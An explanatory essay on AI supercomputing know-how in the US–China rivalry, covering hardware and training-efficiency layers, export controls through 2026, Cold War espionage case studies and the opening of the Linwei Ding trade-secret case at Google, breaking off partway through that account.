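# AI supercomputing know-how in the rivalry between the United States and China, and what espionage adds to it

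## What an AI supercomputer consists of and what can be stolen

An AI supercomputer is a data centre, or several linked ones, in which thousands of specialised chips work together on a single calculation. Companies use these machines to train large AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, and to run them for customers. The United States and China produce nearly all leading models, and both governments see AI as a source of military and economic power. American companies design the best hardware but depend on manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to make it. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted how much of this hardware China may buy.

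The two countries also compete over know-how, including how to manufacture a chip with billions of transistors, connect ten thousand such chips, and keep a training run going for months while parts of the machine break. Some of this knowledge crosses borders through theft, but much of it spreads when researchers publish, firms sell products, engineers change jobs, or a second team works out the same thing independently. The parts of the machine differ in what a thief can take and what a recipient could do with it.

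### From the chip to the model

The basic component is the accelerator, a chip built for the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all the work of training. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. A good one performs 10^15 operations a second or more. A company's compute is the amount of such calculation it has available.

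Designers and factories each hold part of the knowledge about accelerators. The designer has circuit layouts, specifications and test results, nearly all in files that a person with the right access can copy. The factory (TSMC in Taiwan for most of Nvidia's chips, SMIC in mainland China for Huawei's) has the process recipe, the ordered list of hundreds of manufacturing steps with their settings. Engineers write recipes down but adjust them constantly, and much of what they know about why a step fails is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing and documents do not fully convey it. Some knowledge is also built into the machines. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Chinese factories make do with the previous generation, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not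 all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) said that about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable with that approach, against the usual 80%.

An accelerator is idle until the data it needs arrives. Memory makers therefore build high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips with thousands of vertical connections running through it, which sits millimetres from the accelerator. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Packaging joins the memory and the accelerator on a shared base, with wiring far finer than a circuit board's, and TSMC does most of this for Nvidia. Making HBM and packaging it both require recipes and long experience in bonding thin, brittle parts without warping them. The memory makers, the packagers and their suppliers of tools and materials each have part of this knowledge.

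The interconnect is the set of links, network cards and switches that make thousands of accelerators work as one machine. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent American example, in which each rack holds 72 Nvidia GPUs and each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in its rack. The links between racks give each GPU 400 gigabits a second, less than a tenth as much, so the engineers kept the parts of the model that exchange the most data inside a single rack. Nvidia owns the design of the fast links, firms such as Broadcom make switch chips, and the large cloud companies design some of their own network cards. Google's card, the SmartNIC, appears among the trade secrets in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, which announced new charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

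System software divides the work by giving different chips different batches of training text, different layers of the model or different slices of one large multiplication. On big machines it usually does all three at once. The chips have to exchange results at every step, so a single slow machine can hold up the rest. Another program, the cluster manager, assigns jobs to machines and replaces the ones that fail. AI companies and cloud providers hold this knowledge in source code, design documents and records of failures. Reflection AI had its engineers keep a shared failure logbook so each shift could learn from the one before.

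Power and cooling are the least secret part. A rack of 72 current Nvidia GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and operators pump liquid through the racks to remove it. Utilities, equipment makers and building contractors know how to do this and sell the service openly. China builds power plants and grid equipment on a larger scale than any other country and has little to gain from stealing this know-how.

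The training method is a long series of choices about which texts to collect and which to discard, how to structure the model, and how fast it should learn at each stage. Researchers keep these choices in code, datasets and experiment logs, and in their heads. Some are short enough to pass on in conversation. Reflection AI, for instance, found that halving one internal dimension of its model's attention mechanism, from 256 to 128, did not reduce quality and gave it more ready-made software to choose from. A competitor who hears this can skip the experiments behind it.

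Finally, model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are stored in a file. Reflection AI's model, Beam, has 501.3 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without knowing how its makers trained it. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download the file. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence.

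### What better system software is worth

Model weights are the obvious target for theft, while the value of system software is harder to see. Engineers measure it by utilisation, which is the useful arithmetic a machine performs divided by what its chips could perform if they never had to wait. A machine with 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, has a peak speed of 10^19 operations a second. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^18 a second, so a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At 20%, the same run takes about 231 days.

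If utilisation stayed the same, the slower team could make up the difference with another 10,000 accelerators, which would cost $300 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. But utilisation tends to fall on larger machines, so the team would probably need more.

Both percentages are realistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, sets a target of above 40% and says that scattering a job at random across a cluster of 512 GPUs can slow it by a factor of two to three. The cleanest comparison is in *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which describes how ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trained the same size of model on the same 12,288 GPUs with two sets of software. The standard open-source package, Megatron-LM, reached 41.2% utilisation and needed 2.37 days for every 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. ByteDance's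 own system reached 55.2% and needed 1.75 days. ByteDance also altered the model so that more of its work could run in parallel, so system software does not explain the whole gain. But many of the improvements were ordinary engineering. The team found that about 0.5% of the machines ran markedly slower than the others and held up the whole job. Once it removed them, peak utilisation became consistent from run to run. It also cut the time for setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs from 1,047 seconds to under five, which matters a good deal when a job has to restart a hundred times.

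Reflection AI's training run for Beam is a useful check on the arithmetic. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its weights to process each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, and Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company's 6,144 GPUs had a combined peak of about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second and averaged 18% of that. At that rate, training should take between 15 and 16 days of productive work. Reflection AI recorded about 17 productive days in a run that lasted 21.9 days.

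Its utilisation in steady running was 21%, well under half of ByteDance's figure. Utilisation figures are comparable only on the same chips and the same kind of model, so the gap does not mean that its engineering team was worse. Its GPUs were several years newer, with a much higher peak to measure against, and its model used a different small part of its network for each token, which meant more time spent moving data.

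They also leave out downtime. Reflection AI's job stopped and recovered 103 times, and the machine typically took about an hour to return to nearly full speed. Over most of the run, 73.2% of the time went into work that the company kept. After fixes that included better detection of faulty hardware and a different schedule for saving progress, the share rose to 92.3%. The second figure covers only the last 3.4 days, so luck may have helped. If it held, the same chips would do about a quarter more work.

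### Lawful and unlawful routes

ByteDance did not need to steal anything for its improvement, because its engineers started from Megatron-LM, which Nvidia had released with its source code. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains how to combine the different ways of dividing a model and reports results on up to 3,072 GPUs. Reflection AI's training software also began as a version of Megatron-LM. ByteDance then published its own methods in some detail, so a great deal of knowledge about this layer has passed in both directions between the United States and China through publication.

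Buying equipment is another lawful route. The buyer of an accelerator gets its performance but not its secrets, while the buyer of a chipmaking machine usually also gets manuals, training and visits from engineers. A buyer may also take the product apart. Such reverse engineering is generally lawful unless a contract or patent prevents it, but it works much better for some layers than for others. Cutting open a stack of HBM reveals its materials and dimensions, but not the temperatures, pressures and order of steps used to make it. Hiring engineers comes closer to providing that process knowledge, because they may take their general skill to a new employer, though not the old employer's files or the particular secrets they promised to keep.

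Unlawful routes include an employee copying documents before leaving, a competitor paying an insider, and a hacker breaking into a network. The same fact can also be obtained lawfully, so a court has to ask how the recipient got it.

The two main offences under US federal law, both defined in title 18 of the US Code, concern trade secrets. Under section 1839, almost any type of information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Published code therefore does not qualify, but prosecutors said that Google's internal specifications did. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the first in the Ding case, lists the measures that Google took: badge-controlled buildings, logs of file transfers, two-factor authentication, confidentiality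 agreements, and limiting access to the most sensitive files to staff whose work required it.

Section 1832 covers theft of trade secrets. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret without authorisation, that the secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and that the defendant intended to benefit someone economically other than the owner and intended to injure the owner or knew that the offence would do so. Section 1831 covers economic espionage, which consists of the same acts committed with the intent or knowledge that they will benefit a foreign government or its instrumentality or agent. The prosecution need not show any harm to the owner, and the benefit need not be economic. Both sections also punish attempts and conspiracies. An individual faces up to ten years in prison per count under section 1832,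 and up to fifteen years and a $5 million fine under section 1831.

The nationality of a beneficiary therefore does little to determine which offence applies. An engineer who takes files to start a private company in Shanghai commits theft of trade secrets. It becomes economic espionage only if prosecutors can prove a link to the Chinese state, for instance that the state controls the company or that the engineer meant the state to benefit. Prosecutors first charged Ding under section 1832 alone and later added the section 1831 counts, alleging that he intended to benefit the Chinese government.

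### Export controls from 2022 to December 2026

Export controls are a separate body of law, under which a sale can be a crime even if the seller owns everything being sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued its first broad package against China's AI hardware on 7 October 2022. The package required licences for advanced accelerators, for computers that contain them, and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip factories. It also barred Americans from supporting such factories without a licence, which made it harder for China to gain know-how by hiring them.

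The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. The original limits had depended partly on how fast a chip could communicate with other chips, and Nvidia had designed versions with slower links for the Chinese market. The revision dropped that criterion and relied on processing performance. In December 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to HBM, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. The Dutch government has played the decisive role in restricting chipmaking machines. It has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended the ban to the best DUV machines in 2023.

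In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it loosened the controls on chips further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The conditions include limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, tests by an independent American laboratory, and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

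US export policy changed direction again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres outside China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 750 of them would need more than four years for the training run in the example above, even at 40% utilisation. The rule also requires licences for exports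 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on. These requirements also cover related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so they restrict some kinds of know-how directly. But the rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its specific controls on model weights.

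Congress may soon go further. As Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict more chipmaking machines and would require foreign toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under the January policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the extension of the controls to affiliates of blacklisted firms on hold until 10 January 2027.

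All this makes know-how more valuable to China. A company that cannot buy twice as many accelerators has more reason to want software that doubles the utilisation of those it has, and a chip factory that cannot buy EUV machines has more reason to want methods that raise the yield from its DUV machines. These gains multiply, so if yield rose from 40% to 80% and utilisation from 20% to 40%, the same number of wafers would give four times the useful compute.

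The controls may also push knowledge out through lawful routes. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times expects that, if ASML could no longer service its machines in China, a local company, Shanghai Aishengna, would take over the work, hire ASML's Chinese staff, take the machines apart and mine their data. This is one person's forecast, in an article that opposes the MATCH Act, and Congress has since softened the provision on servicing. But Chinese companies do have an incentive to acquire this knowledge. Analysts at the broker Bernstein estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, though the figure does not separate invention from copying.

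By forcing China onto different hardware, the controls make some American secrets more tempting and others harder to use. A chipmaking recipe written for EUV machines is of limited help to a factory that has none, and software that Google's engineers tuned for TPUs will not run on Huawei's chips until somebody rewrites much of it.

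## How stolen knowledge becomes capability, with three Cold War cases

To use stolen knowledge, the recipient needs matching equipment, people who understand the material, the practical skill that its owners never wrote down, suppliers of the right parts, and enough time before the knowledge goes out of date. Most research on these needs concerns firms and laboratories that copied each other lawfully. There were large cases of theft during the Cold War, however, and historians can now read many of the archives. Three of these cases turned out very differently: the Soviet atomic bomb, the Soviet bloc's copy of an IBM computer, and East Germany's industrial espionage of the 1970s and 1980s.

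### What a recipient needs

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's staff already know about related subjects. A research department therefore produces both its own discoveries and people who can follow the discoveries of others. Survey data on American manufacturers broadly fitted the idea. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to see what it is missing, and so never start again. If the same holds for countries, a country that steals knowledge instead of doing research will gradually get worse at using what it steals.

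Even a capable recipient may find that the documents leave out something essential. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, follows British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Collins found that nobody built a working laser from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had dealt in person with people who had already made one work, and help from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

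Some of the laboratories were guarded with each other, but the larger problem was that the builders did not know which details mattered. Collins later described one such detail, the wire between a capacitor and an electrode, which had to be shorter than about 20 centimetres. Some early builders had kept it short only because of how they happened to mount the parts, so they did not know to warn others about its length.

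In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record and weapons designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons too. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, they argued, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and a country that wanted them back would have to reinvent much of the craft instead of copying it. Their definition of tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, leaves open whether anyone could ever write it down.

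An American experiment in the 1960s seems to point the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore weapons laboratory in California recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons, gave them only unclassified material, and asked for a credible bomb design. They produced one, but they worked on paper and never had to make plutonium, machine it or set off a test. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a real programme requires, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, a test site, and an institution that can manage a very large construction project. The experiment suggests that physicists can work out a design for themselves, so a stolen design may be worth less than its secrecy implies.

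Theft can save a country a great deal of time and still leave it behind, which makes the benefit hard to measure. Suppose the leader releases a new generation of some technology every two years, and a follower would need five years to develop the current one alone. If a stolen design cuts that to three, the follower saves two years, but its product still appears a year after the leader's next generation. People disagree about the Cold War cases partly because some measure the time saved and others measure the gap that remains.

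### Does complexity protect the leader?

American officials have often described Chinese espionage as a disaster for the United States. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, warned in the Washington Post that it could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". The best-known academic reply is *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, by the political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2018), which argues that imitation has become harder over the past century even though information travels more easily.

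The Gillis' reasoning starts from the number of parts in a modern weapon and the number of ways those parts affect each other. Both have grown enormously. The onboard software of American fighter aircraft, for example, went from about a thousand lines of code in the F-4 of the late 1950s to several million in the F-35. More parts mean more possible faults, so each part has to meet a tighter standard. If a machine has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole machine works 37% of the time. For the machine to work 90% of the time, each part has to work 99.99% of the time. Real aircraft have back-up systems, so this overstates the problem, but adding parts still raises the standard for each one. The Gillis wrote in War on the Rocks that "extremely minor mistakes and imperfections" can cause a whole system to fail.

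Engineers learn to prevent such faults by testing and correcting one product for years. The resulting knowledge is spread across teams, laboratories and suppliers, and general industrial skill is a poor substitute for it. A spy who copies the drawings gets the design that this testing produced, but not the ability to diagnose the next fault.

The Gillis compare Imperial Germany's battleships with China's stealth fighters. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* within a few years, largely with its existing industries. China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive espionage, and had particular difficulty with jet engines. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft.

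Robert Farley, an American political scientist, accepted much of this but objected to its scope. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he argued that many of the weapons governments worry about are far simpler than a stealth fighter, and that a wide range of industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles. An imitator also may not need to match the original. According to testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, a mixture of sustained research spending, better manufacturing and "a healthy dose of espionage" has made Chinese weapons good enough for many buyers, at a much lower price. The stealth example is also dated, because China has since put several hundred J-20 stealth fighters into service, the newer ones with Chinese engines. The Gillis' argument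 works better as an explanation of why imitation is slow and expensive than as a prediction that it will fail.

For AI, the more important objection is that a digital copy is exact. Five million lines of code are no harder to copy than five thousand, and nobody has to relearn the skill that went into writing them. Model weights are the extreme case, because a thief can run the file even though no engineer fully understands how the numbers in it relate to each other. Complexity therefore does little to protect a finished product that the recipient can run unchanged, but it matters when the recipient has to manufacture the product, adapt it to other equipment or develop its successor.

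### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet bomb project had some of the most valuable stolen documents in history. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, supplied the most important ones, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, supplied others. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history in English, reports from Britain early in the war helped persuade the Soviet government to start a small project and later steered its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, towards plutonium. In 1945 Fuchs handed over a description of the plutonium bomb, including the materials and dimensions of its main parts.

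The bomb worked by implosion, in which a shell of shaped explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The Americans had reorganised their laboratory around this method in 1944, after discovering that a simpler one, firing one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium from a reactor. Soviet physicists could go straight to implosion. They also had public guidance. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project, and a Soviet publisher soon printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

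Soviet industry still had to make the plutonium, and for that it needed uranium, of which the country had very little in 1945. Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb, later recalled Kurchatov telling him that this find had saved about a year. Several hundred thousand prisoners, soldiers and miners opened mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe and built the plants. The first production reactor, in the Urals, started up in June 1948. Despite the stolen papers, its fuel elements swelled and their aluminium casings corroded, and the operators had to shut it down for about two months in early 1949 to repair it.

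Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected that the intelligence might be a trap, and only a few people knew where it came from. The scientists therefore checked the measurements and calculations for themselves instead of simply following the drawings. On 29 August 1949 they tested a bomb that closely resembled the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years. These are informed guesses, but another Soviet test supports them. In 1951 the same laboratory exploded a bomb of its own design that weighed about half as much as the copy and was roughly twice as powerful. The Soviet designers were capable of the work,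 and the stolen design mainly helped them succeed sooner.

The saving was no larger because the project was held up by plutonium production, not design. Fuchs delivered his description in 1945, but the reactor did not produce enough plutonium for a bomb until the middle of 1949. Better drawings would hardly have produced a bomb sooner.

The Soviet bomb project is evidence that tacit knowledge does not decide everything. British scientists had helped build the first bombs at Los Alamos, yet Britain still needed more than five years to get from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. The Soviet Union, which had almost no personal contact with the American builders, needed four years from August 1945. It had better documents than Collins's laser builders, first-rate physicists, and a government that would spend almost anything, so its scientists could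 recreate the tacit knowledge by experiment.

### The copy of the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs, so customers could buy a larger machine without rewriting their software. The Soviet Union at the time built many kinds of computer that could not run each other's programs, and most had little software. In December 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a single compatible family, and over the next two years officials settled on the System/360 as the model. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project, which became known as the Unified System, or Ryad.

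Glitz and Meyersson (2017) report in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* that by 1970 East German experts had already acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and that by 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

The Soviet bloc's engineers built their own hardware with the components they could get, rather than copying IBM's circuits part for part. They worked from IBM's public manuals, which described the instructions each machine executed and how its parts connected. Despite Western export controls, they obtained IBM's operating systems through intermediaries and adapted them. The software was the main attraction, because thousands of programmers had written it at enormous expense. Anyone could copy it in an afternoon, but it would run unchanged only on a machine that behaved like IBM's, so six countries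 spent years imitating the computer.

Sergei Lebedev, designer of the BESM-6, the fastest Soviet computer of the day, opposed the decision. So did Bashir Rameev, another leading designer, who favoured working with the British company ICL. In *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, the Ukrainian computer scientist Boris Malinovsky presents the choice as a disaster that broke up strong design teams and condemned the country to follow IBM. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called it the greatest American victory of the Cold War. The timing partly supports these critics, since the first Unified System machines came out in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the successor to the System/360.

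Defenders reply that the critics compare the copy with an imaginary alternative. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who later directed the Unified System, argued that Soviet users needed a large stock of working software and that domestic industry could not write it soon. The American specialists N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978), also saw the project as a real advance for users, who for the first time had a broad range of compatible machines in large numbers. Original design also continued. Factories made the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's institute developed the Elbrus line, which had its own architecture, mainly for the military.

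The defenders make the stronger case about users, and the critics are probably right that the choice tied the civilian industry to IBM's decisions. But the copying is hard to blame for all of the later gap, because Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips and disk drives, and any native design would have depended on the same factories. Soviet industry's technological weakness was also broader and older than the project. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that found no major branch of Soviet industry where the average technology in use matched that of the United States or Western Europe. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) adds that Soviet acquisitions often ended in technical dead ends. A stolen operating system could make a mediocre computer much more useful,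 but the computer's components still limited its speed and reliability.

### What East Germany gained from the Stasi's spies

The bomb and the computer are single projects, so historians can only guess what would have happened without theft. Records from East Germany let them come closer to measuring the effect of espionage. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants delivered from the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords.

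The Stasi gathered technology partly in response to requests from industry. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 one informant delivered the manufacturing technology, and another supplied logic technology and a sample chip.

The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the keywords to assign the items to 16 branches of industry. They then compared the flow of stolen information with total factor productivity, which is the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For each industry they estimated an equation of this form:

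change over three years in ln(West German productivity ÷ East German productivity) = ρ × (stolen items ÷ East German output) + the effects of the gap in patents, the initial productivity gap, the industry and the year

If theft helped, ρ should be negative, because more stolen information should shrink the gap or slow its growth. In Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper, ρ is −0.049. For an industry that received one standard deviation more information, the gap fell by 6.9 log points (roughly 7%) relative to other industries over three years.

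This correlation could mislead, because the Stasi might have sent more spies into industries where it already expected East Germany to catch up. When Glitz and Meyersson used changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably did not plan, such as the loss of productive informants who retired or changed jobs, the estimated effect more than doubled. They also tested whether East German spying predicted productivity in 18 other developed countries, which never saw the information. It did not, apart from a weak result for Luxembourg in the wrong direction. The estimates are imprecise because there are only 16 industries, but it is hard to think of an ordinary coincidence that would produce the whole pattern.

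The final article, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), puts the effect higher than the working paper, whose figure was only about 6%. It concludes that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. This means spying left East German productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, the figure given in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). The working paper and the final article use the same archive, so the difference between their estimates gives some idea of how much the answer depends on the statistical model.

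In the working paper's data, West German industry was still 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. Without the spying, the ratio would have been 3.1 on the earlier estimate and about 3.3 on the later one.

The benefit was very uneven. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to the West German level, a given amount of stolen information narrowed the gap about six times as much as in the third quarter. In the quarter where East Germany was furthest behind, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict this pattern. The Stasi, however, concentrated on computers and electronics, where East Germany was far behind. Two-thirds of the items that the economists could assign to an industry concerned that one. Two decades of intensive theft slowed East Germany's decline in electronics but didn't stop it. West German electronics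 was 4.8 times as productive as East German electronics in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. Without spying, the estimated ratio for 1989 is 6.6.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from a small number of items. The Stasi's evaluators gave their highest grade to 2.8% of the items they assessed, and these had by far the largest estimated effect per item. Items with low grades also appear to have helped, while the much more numerous average ones did not. Still, the results suggest that the number of files stolen is a poor measure of a theft's value.

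Spying also displaced research. Industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents in East Germany, while West German patenting did not change. In the working paper's simulations, this loss offset about a quarter of what the theft would otherwise have added. Meyersson told *Science*, as quoted by OODA Loop, that espionage is "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

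Historians who have followed individual projects are more negative. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) centers on Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electronics trader who worked for the Stasi. In 1985 he persuaded the Japanese firm Toshiba to sell East Germany equipment and know-how for 256-kilobit memory chips for 25 million Deutsche Marks, in breach of Western export controls. When Toshiba grew nervous and asked East Germany to destroy the designs, Ronneberger dipped copies in acid in front of its representatives and kept the originals.

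He had obtained nearly everything that theft could supply, but East Germany still could not make the chips at a reasonable cost. Its factories had trouble keeping their production rooms clean enough, and shortages typical of the planned economy interrupted the work. Each chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, while similar ones sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54. As Zatlin recounts, East Germany began mass production of 16-bit processors about seven and a half years after the United States, and in 1989 it produced a 32-bit processor from stolen Intel designs. By then it had spent 14 billion Deutsche Marks on microelectronics.

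These findings are compatible. Zatlin found that East Germany could not compete with the West in chips, while Glitz and Meyersson found that its industry as a whole would probably have been less productive without stolen information. Kristie Macrakis, a historian who had long argued that the programme failed, told *Science* that the economists had "basically quantified" her work, according to Georgia Tech. The difference between chips and industry as a whole matters most for the costs. Glitz and Meyersson estimate gains in the billions of euros a year, against an operating budget for the foreign intelligence service of some tens of millions of marks. Spying looks like an extraordinary bargain by that comparison, but the budget excludes the factories, which accounted for most of the spending in chipmaking.

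### When theft helps

East Germany is not a close match for modern China. It had little access to Western trade, investment or universities, and so fewer lawful ways to learn, and its companies hardly competed with West German ones for customers. There is less modern evidence on what thieves gain than on what victims lose. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, compiled 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, with China as the beneficiary in 80% of them. Firms that lost information saw revenue and research spending fall by about 40% within five years, while firms that foiled the attempt saw no such fall. Yet the economists found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained market share in the affected industries. These results cover only cases that became public, and export figures miss sales inside China and military uses. Still,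 they show that a victim's loss is a poor measure of a recipient's gain, so studies of modern cases have to measure the recipient's gain directly.

The Cold War cases suggest six conditions, each of which an outsider can at least partly check.

| Theft helps more when | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| The recipient was already close to the leader in that field | Papers, patents or working products from before the theft |
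| Missing knowledge was the main thing delaying the recipient | Whether shortages of chips, machines, materials or money would have caused the same delay |
| The stolen item works with equipment the recipient has or can get | The chips, tools, software and suppliers that the item assumes |
| The recipient can obtain or rebuild the tacit part | Experienced people it hired, or its budget and time for repeated trials |
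| The technology stays useful for longer than the recipient takes to apply it | The dates of the theft, of the recipient's first working product, and of the leader's next generation |
| The recipient keeps up its own research | Its research spending, patents and original designs after the theft |

The condition about timing has some modern support. Kao and Tadepalli found the largest revenue losses in industries that spend relatively little on research, where an established technology keeps its value for years. A leading AI model may be out of date within months, so a stolen item has much less time to be useful.

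Money can also make up for the lack of some conditions more easily than others. The Soviet government made up for missing skill by paying for years of experiments. East Germany spent heavily on chips, but the ones it produced were expensive and several years late because its factories could not keep pace with a technology that rivals renewed every few years.

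## What a Google engineer took, and whether it could be used

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best documented case of an insider taking AI supercomputing knowledge from an American company. Prosecutors showed a San Francisco jury his notes, chat messages and login records, and both sides called experts to testify about what the documents were worth. The recipient gained almost nothing from the theft, though a stronger company might have gained more from the same documents.

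### The copying

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He had trained in Dalian and Los Angeles and had worked for two American chip-design firms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job included making GPUs work efficiently on AI jobs and gave him authorised access to documents about the rest of the system. The Wire China (2026), which covered the trial, reported that he took notes constantly. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop.

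In August 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China, who eventually put him in touch with six companies, but the feedback was discouraging. Meituan, a delivery company, thought he had too little experience in GPU research and development. Another company pointed out that Google builds most of its infrastructure for itself, so its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. Google's documents might be hard to use elsewhere for the same reason.

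In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a data security start-up. On 21 May he converted 129 notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He uploaded nearly 600 documents that spring and summer, and continued at intervals until May 2023. A member of Google's security team testified that pasting the text into Notes removed the authors' names and folder locations that the company's monitoring software looked for.

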